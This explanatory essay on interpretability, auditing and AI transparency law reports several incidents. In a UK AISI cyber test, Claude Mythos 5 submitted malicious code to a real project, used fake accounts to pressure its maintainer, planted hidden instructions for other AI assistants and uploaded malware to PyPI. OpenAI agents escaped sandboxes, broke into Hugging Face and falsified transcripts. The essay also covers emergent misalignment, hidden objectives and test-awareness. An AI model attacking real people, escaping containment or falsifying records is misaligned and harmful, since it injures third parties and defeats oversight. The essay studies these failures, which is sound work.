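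The three teams with access to the weights and training data discovered the objective, but the fourth team, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams' methods included testing the model with unusual prompts, searching the training data, and splitting the activations into interpretable features, as researchers also do when they build attribution graphs. Tools designed to explain what happens inside a network therefore helped test the general claim that the network was trying to help its users.

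This supports Casper and colleagues, but it is one small experiment. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so comparing them with the fourth team cannot show which mattered. The training data also contained documents about the flaws that the model exploited. If a model acquired an objective that nobody had planted, auditors might find nothing so revealing in its training data.

### Replaying an attack

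The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has since investigated a real failure that occurred during its own testing in July 2026. It was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks by having each one try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos 5 model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in 9 of its 43 runs.

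In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

During the run, Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", which suggested that it attacked the maintainer because it had mistaken a real person for a character in the exercise. If so, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

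On long tasks, the software periodically condenses the model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from that. The investigators took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added from 0 to 16 clarifications, in steps of two, and let the model continue 25 times for each number. The clarifications suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions, so the model could not harm anyone.

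The investigators also questioned the model directly. With about four clarifications, it began to answer more often than not that the attack was outside the exercise and would harm a real person, but its attack rate did not change. With all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the investigators also added a section to the summary to tell it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

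These replays are interventions on the model's input. Mythos 5 still attacked when the summary supplied the missing information about the maintainer, so the lack of that information does not explain the attack. The explicit ban did make a difference, which means that Mythos 5 attacked rather than stopped partly because nothing in its summary expressly told it not to.

The investigators tested the ban only together with all 16 clarifications, so they did not show that it would have worked alone. The attack rate can also hide smaller effects when a model attacks in every run. The clarifications may have weakened the model's tendency to attack, but not enough to stop an attack, much as removing the original applicant's missed payments lowers the score without reversing the refusal.

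A separate investigation by Anthropic makes this second possibility less likely to be the full explanation. In an earlier cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public repository of Python programs. Anthropic replayed that run from the point where the model was about to commit to this plan. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. With or without the evidence, the model took actions outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of replays, even though this rate was high enough to fall substantially.

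Anthropic did find changes that mattered. When one line stated outright that the model had reached a live computer on the public internet, it never uploaded the software by the original route, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. The timing of a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task mattered too:

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
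|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

This is closer to what Woodward requires of an explanation than a single what-if claim is, because it shows how the result varies as one factor changes. It also helps people who run such tests, because it suggests repeating a task's limits often. But one replay in ten continued right after the reminder, so repeating the limits is no substitute for cutting off the internet.

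### What the replays leave unexplained

The replays do not explain why an explicit ban stopped Mythos 5 but information about real people did not. To find out, AISI examined the reasons the model gave and listed 15 kinds of argument that it judged invalid. The most common appeared in 90 per cent of Mythos 5's answers about whether the maintainer was real. In this argument, the model treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers use such assistants.

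Every invalid argument AISI found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues infer that the model engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning". They suggest that training may have favoured reasoning that reached whatever conclusion let the model continue a task. But they had no detailed information about the training, and they acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect. They also relied heavily on the model's own reasoning and answers, which can leave out what influenced it.

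Anthropic had the access that AISI lacked. In the PyPI case, it examined the model's activations with tools that describe them in words. The results weakly suggested that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, but Anthropic warns that one of these tools can produce made-up explanations. Anthropic also reviewed its training data and models and could not identify a single root cause. Attribution graphs would be hard to apply because each traces one word, and the PyPI run contained nearly 1,900 actions.

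An auditor with complete access can still fail to find what inside a model caused a failure. For some purposes, it is enough to know which inputs caused it. A regulator, for example, can require testers to isolate their systems from the internet without knowing which activations led to an attack. But a developer who claims to have removed the underlying tendency needs better evidence than a lower attack rate.

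AISI's wider tests illustrate the difficulty. AISI placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3 per cent and 0 per cent. So the July attack was not an isolated case, and the newer Anthropic models looked much safer.

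The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to recognise that AISI was testing whether they would behave well, while Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs. AISI therefore cannot say how much of the improvement would carry over to situations that a model does not recognise as a test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of runs its reasoning correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. Black-box tests can reveal a pattern across many runs, but auditors need other evidence to know whether the pattern will continue outside the tests.

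### How much do developers disclose?

AISI could study these models closely because their developers cooperated, but most auditors and regulators have to start from what companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a ranking led by Stanford University, scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and how people used their models after release.

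Stanford University (2025) reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Part of the overall fall may come from changes to the index. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers replaced some indicators and made others harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time, which can change the average even if the other companies' scores stay the same. The website gives the 2025 average as 41, still four points higher than in 2023.

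The index measures whether companies disclose information, so a company could score well by publishing bad results. The low score for training data still matters to auditors, because the teams that found the hidden objective had training data and the team that failed to find it did not.

Regulators are divided over whether current disclosures are adequate. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 people about generative AI. Among policymakers and policy advisers, 49 per cent said that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53 per cent of people who build AI systems and 28 per cent of users. The researchers recruited only 56 policymakers, mostly through personal contacts, so the 49 per cent figure is a rough guide. They also cite research suggesting that fixed documents may lack the information regulators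 need to enforce the law, and may soon go out of date because developers keep changing their systems.

### What does the law require developers to disclose?

Several laws now require some disclosures. In the EU's AI Act, Article 13 covers high-risk systems, and Article 53 covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The American state laws in the table apply to large developers of the most advanced models.

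| Law | Main disclosures | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions for organisations that use a high-risk system, including its purpose, accuracy and known risks | 2 August 2026 for listed uses in the Act as adopted; the European Commission proposed a delay to 2 December 2027 at the latest |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model, and a public summary of the training content | 2 August 2025 for new models; 2 August 2027 for older ones |
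| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, reports on new models, and reports of serious safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework, and reports of serious safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Duties similar to New York's, and annual independent audits | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

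The details for New York come from *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), an article in the trade publication The Paypers. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that the Illinois law is the first state law to require such audits.

Most of these rules reveal little about any single output. Article 13 comes closest, requiring a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its outputs. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe what the system can provide to help explain those outputs. A lender that buys a network could use this information to explain why it refused a loan, but the article does not require the developer to explain each refusal. People affected by a decision have to rely on separate rights to an explanation.

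Article 53 and the state laws require disclosures that are less closely tied to individual outputs. A summary of training content may show that a model learned from medical websites, but not why it gave one patient a dangerous answer. A safety framework describes how a company intends to assess and limit severe risks across its models.

Incident reports concern particular events, but they are due before anyone is likely to know the causes. AISI detected the July incident on 28 July, published its first report on 4 August, and published its causal investigation on 23 October, nearly three months after the incident. A developer with 72 hours, or even 15 days, can usually report what happened and how it responded, but will seldom have time to run hundreds of replays to find out why it happened.

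Early causal claims can also be wrong. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, including the PyPI upload, and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. After the replays, Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards believing this despite considerable evidence against it. The company acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said. Regulators could reduce this risk by asking for a quick report of the facts and a later report on the causes.

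### Can anyone check the disclosures?

A disclosure is more useful if someone outside the company can test it, and EU regulators have some power to do so. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to request documents about a general-purpose model and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code. For high-risk systems, national authorities can demand source code only when they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other checks or found them insufficient.

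California relies more on penalties and employees. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, and it protects certain employees who report dangers. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe the redactions in general terms and justify them. Outside readers cannot tell whether the redacted passages would weaken the company's conclusions.

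Independent reviewers can sometimes answer that question. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that one of its models might sabotage people's work. METR found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked, and thought the evidence was reasonably complete. It needed more than the public report to reach that view, and says it received internal materials and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

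Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed this claim using non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. Someone with only the published report might not have been able to judge this.

METR could carry out these reviews because Anthropic agreed to share the material, but other companies can decline. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced models to have annual independent audits.

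## What does each goal give developers?

Developers can inspect and change a network's internal parts, while outsiders may only be able to query it. Developers need to find faults, correct each one without causing others, and decide whether a model is fit to release. A causal account of the network's internal parts is most valuable to them because they can change the parts it describes.

Suppose the lender decides its network is too harsh on people with a debt of 1.5 and three missed payments, whose score is exactly 1. A developer who looks only at scores might raise the threshold for refusal slightly above 1. The network would then also approve people with a debt of exactly 2 and up to two missed payments, whom the lender still wants to refuse. A developer who knows that h1 and h2 each contribute 0.5 can instead change the constant in h2 from −4 to −4.5. The score falls to 0.5, and the network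 still refuses everyone with a debt of 2 or more, because h1 alone is enough. The developer can also predict that, as a side effect, someone with no debt and five missed payments will now get a loan.

Experiments on the network can't show whether the lender meant to refuse that person, but the design records might. A developer who takes over the network from a colleague should read those records before changing anything.

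Developers have achieved a great deal without causal explanations. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a field that advances mostly through large experiments and benchmark scores, often without anyone knowing why a method works. A developer can retrain a model on new data and keep whichever version scores better. This works as long as the tests detect the faults that matter.

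### Faults that nobody suspects

In 2022 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether post-hoc explanations can reveal a fault that the developer does not already suspect. They trained networks on images with a planted false clue, such as a small tag, a stripe or a blurred background, so they knew what each network had wrongly learned to rely on. They tried three kinds of explanation: feature attributions, scores for the importance of human concepts, and lists of the training images that most influenced an output.

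The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know which clue to look for, especially when the clue was a blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes highlighted a clue in networks that did not rely on it. A developer who already suspects that a network relies on the tag hardly needs an explanation, since they can remove the tag from some images and see whether the outputs change.

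Newer methods that look inside language models have explained some puzzling errors. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions in an experiment correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer. They found that features for detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature to turn the model's attention away from the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent.

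A developer could act on this causal account, though the researchers present it as an early result. It does not show whether the wrong answers are a fault. A developer may want the model to withhold help from someone who plans harm, and to say so openly. Suppressing the feature might also weaken ordinary refusals, so the developer would have to test those before using suppression as a fix.

Other searches for a cause fail. In an example from the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal for this research, researchers tried to trace why a model had refused a request. One candidate feature could not explain the refusal by itself, because it was more active on the question "How do I detect a bomb?", which the model answered. When the researchers traced back from other features, they mostly reached corrections, as with the scrambled request for malicious software.

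### Why narrow training can spoil a whole model

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means adapting it by training it further on a small set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure computer code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. The team, at OpenAI, first showed that fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as insecure code. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, as the transcoder does for attribution graphs. Theirs had 2.1 million features, and they narrowed these down in three steps:

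1. They gave the original and fine-tuned models the same 44 prompts, and picked out the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most.
2. They added each of these features to the original model's activations to see whether it would start to misbehave. They kept the ten with the strongest effects, and checked whether subtracting them made the fine-tuned models stop.
3. They read the texts that most strongly activated those ten features.

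Adding or subtracting a feature in this way is called steering. The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", responded to lines spoken by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm. The researchers adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10 per cent of the answers became incoherent, which makes it less likely that steering had merely damaged the model.

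GPT-4o may have learned to imitate many characters from its original training texts. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then strengthen the characters who give such advice, along with their other habits. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts without reducing its accuracy, whereas one of the sarcasm features did reduce it.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four openly available models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They selected 126 features that had changed during fine-tuning and whose descriptions seemed relevant. Steering with 25 of these produced misaligned answers. In the largest model, steering with one feature made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after harmful fine-tuning. Features chosen at random from the most changed ones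 almost never had this effect.

How much a feature's activation changed during fine-tuning did not predict whether steering with it would cause misalignment. A developer who only compared activations before and after fine-tuning would therefore have a list of candidate features, and would still need to intervene on them to find which ones cause misalignment. The features that caused the most misalignment were not always the best ones to suppress. In two of the models, suppressing the top feature did not reliably stop the misbehaviour, so that feature was sufficient but not necessary, like h1 in the original refusal.

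*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant part of a model before any harmful fine-tuning and compares its effects with those of random parts of the same size. It concludes that the persona is a pre-existing cause. These tests address the possible objection that the features merely describe a model that has already gone wrong.

### Did finding the cause lead to a repair?

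Developers can also repair a model by steering it. Vetter and colleagues reduced one model's rate of misaligned answers from 27.5 to 1.25 per cent by strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty, which harmful fine-tuning had weakened. Steering did not make the models' answers more coherent, though, and models fine-tuned on harmful answers about security were harder to correct than those fine-tuned on harmful medical answers.

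Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning the model again on good examples was a simpler repair. About 120 samples of secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1 per cent, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. This repair didn't require knowing about the toxic persona. However, some kinds of misbehaviour remained above their original levels, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice may have stopped the fault from spreading to other subjects without removing its source.

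The features were more useful for detecting the problem. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with only 5 per cent bad data, although the model still scored 0 per cent on the misalignment tests. The tests detected misalignment only when bad examples made up 25 per cent of the health data or 75 per cent of the code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model passed the main misalignment tests, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

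This partly meets the challenge that Adebayo and colleagues posed, since the feature gave a warning that ordinary tests missed. But the researchers had found the feature by studying misbehaviour they already knew about. When they repeated the first step without the prompts that revealed the misbehaviour, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features that had increased most. A developer who didn't know what was wrong would have had to read the list and recognise that these four mattered. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy because the fine-tuning was short, covered a narrow subject and had an obvious effect.

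A developer might also want to remove the cause from the training data. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found many about villains, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably produce coherent misaligned answers, even when they were reformatted as replies to questions. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material produced such answers in up to 10.8 per cent of cases. So it is unclear whether deleting the web documents would have prevented the problem.

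The developers of the four models had not disclosed their training data, so Vetter and colleagues also had to use a public collection of documents as a substitute. This lack of transparency limited the causal explanation they could give, because they could not establish whether any particular document had helped to create a harmful feature.

### Is the model fit to release?

Before releasing a model, developers run tests and usually report the results in a system card. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how looking inside the model changed the interpretation of the test results in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never took the misaligned action in 100 scenarios designed to elicit it, but in more than 80 per cent of them its output mentioned that the scenario might be a test.

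Anthropic's researchers wanted to know how the model would behave without that suspicion. They looked for patterns of activation that seemed to represent it, and found some by comparing the model's activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". When they steered the model away from these patterns, it mentioned tests less often. With some patterns, the rate of misaligned actions rose to as much as 8 or 9 per cent, though it mostly stayed between 0 and 5 per cent. Steering along random patterns had neither effect, so the changes probably didn't come just from disturbing the model.

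The experiment shows that the model's suspicion was one reason for its perfect score, but not that the model was only pretending to behave well. Anthropic thinks recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even the worst result was no higher than the previous model's rate of about 11 per cent, which helps developers decide whether to replace that model. However, steering only partly removed the suspicion, so the rate without any suspicion could be higher.

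*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar use of internal analysis before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. Training rewards a description for helping with the reconstruction, even if it is false, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those without it. Some succeeded without access to the model's training data, whereas the successful teams in the earlier audit for a hidden objective had used such data.

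Developers can investigate the causes of a failure only if they keep the model and good records. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Henry, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. Nobody could therefore replay the model's decisions with one thing changed, the method AISI and Anthropic used with Mythos 5.

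### From complete explanations to useful tools

Many interpretability researchers once hoped to reverse-engineer a network completely and explain anything it did. In December 2025 the team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped aiming for this. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives several reasons. More capable models had let researchers test new questions experimentally. Progress towards complete explanations had been disappointing, and most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered most, such as long reasoning and agents' actions in complicated environments.

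Sparse autoencoders, for example, disappointed the team. It spent much of 2024 trying to improve them, and measured progress largely by how accurately a few features could reconstruct a network's activations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that nobody knew what a smaller reconstruction error meant in practice. The team had expected classifiers built from these features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they largely did not.

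The team now judges its work by whether it solves a specific problem, and tries simple methods first, such as steering, changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. One problem it suggests is predicting which prompt changes will stop an unwanted behaviour. This is a what-if question in Woodward's sense, so the team is still looking for causes. It now seeks causal claims that answer one practical question instead of complete accounts of a network.

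Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers may become less able to catch problems by reading what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic also needs to explain serious incidents and predict how training will affect a model's behaviour.

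Some researchers regret the change. In the discussion that followed DeepMind's announcement, one critic argued that great discoveries rarely come from people who plan for a particular benefit, and asked readers to imagine Newton trying to predict the uses of mechanics before he had invented it. Another participant replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. The pragmatic approach is clearly better for a developer who has to decide this month whether to release a model. But a tool aimed at one known problem, such as a model detecting that it is being tested, gives little assurance about problems nobody has thought of, which a complete explanation would have covered.

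### Building a network that is easier to trace

Developers can also try to simplify the network itself. Inherently interpretable models cannot replace language models, so in November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried a compromise in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models while forcing nearly all the weights to zero, so that each unit had only a few connections.

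The researchers then looked for the smallest part of each model that could still perform a simple task when the activations of everything else were replaced with their average values. One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One unit detected quotation marks, and another distinguished single from double ones. An attention head then found the opening mark and copied its type to the end of the text. This circuit still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they removed the circuit's few connections.

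Across a set of such tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed model size, removing more weights made circuits simpler but the model less capable. Using larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

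Given that drawback, no company would replace its main product with a sparse model. Developers might still learn from small sparse models how networks typically solve certain problems, then check whether a large model does the same. Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with connections that translate between their activations, so that people could study the sparse model to understand the ordinary one. They describe those results as preliminary.

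### What does each goal cost?

Causal explanation takes a lot of skilled work and computing power. An attribution graph for a short prompt can take a person hours to understand. Vetter and colleagues describe their selection of features as resource-intensive and subjective, and they lacked the resources to search systematically through the layers of their four models. Simple steering takes much less work and computing power, as the work on Sonnet 4.5 shows, but the developer must already have a good idea of what to look for.

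Explanations can also give away the model. Smitha Milli and colleagues proved in 2019 that someone can reconstruct a network with one hidden layer from explanations that state how sensitive its output is to each input. Suppose the lender tells applicants how much their score would rise with each extra unit of debt and each extra missed payment. A rival submits two invented applications, both with two missed payments:

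| Debt | Rise per unit of debt | Rise per missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |

The sensitivities differ because h2 is active only in the second case. Subtracting the first row from the second gives 1 and 1, which are the weights of h2. With a few more applications, the rival can find that the change happens at a debt of 2. Debt and missed payments total 4 at that point, so the constant must be −4. A large network is much harder to copy, but detailed explanations still give a rival more information per query than decisions alone.

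Explanations can also leak training data. Reza Shokri and colleagues showed in 2021 that some feature attributions help an attacker work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. Explanations that show the most similar training examples can reveal people's records directly. The lender can reduce these risks by explaining only real decisions, limiting how many applications one person can submit, and giving reasons in words instead of precise sensitivities. Each measure also makes the explanations less useful to an honest auditor.

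Transparency has other drawbacks for developers. A detailed account of the training data and methods may help competitors, and a published description of a security filter may help people evade it. Documents also go out of date. If the lender retrains its network every month, last year's error rates describe a network it no longer uses. The lender can rerun its tests automatically after each change, but someone still has to check that the stated purpose and known limits are accurate.

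These drawbacks grow when a system consists of several language models that pass work to one another. In *"So There's a Catch-22 Here"*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who both built and used such systems. Some wanted transparency mainly for developers. One of them thought developers needed to see the inner workings to find bugs, but that it was too early to offer users much transparency. Others wanted users to know what a system could not do, which product descriptions rarely mention. Another participant thought developers needed detail to isolate a bug, while users were better served by a summary they could trust.

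The study included only 13 people from one company, so it cannot show how common these views are. Naik and colleagues regard the views as complementary. One participant proposed a log that might serve both groups by letting developers and users follow the messages between agents step by step. If one agent misreads a figure and three others build on the mistake, a developer could use the log to correct that message, rerun the later steps and see whether the final answer changes. But the log would also store any confidential material users gave the system, so the developer would have to decide who may read it and how long to keep it.
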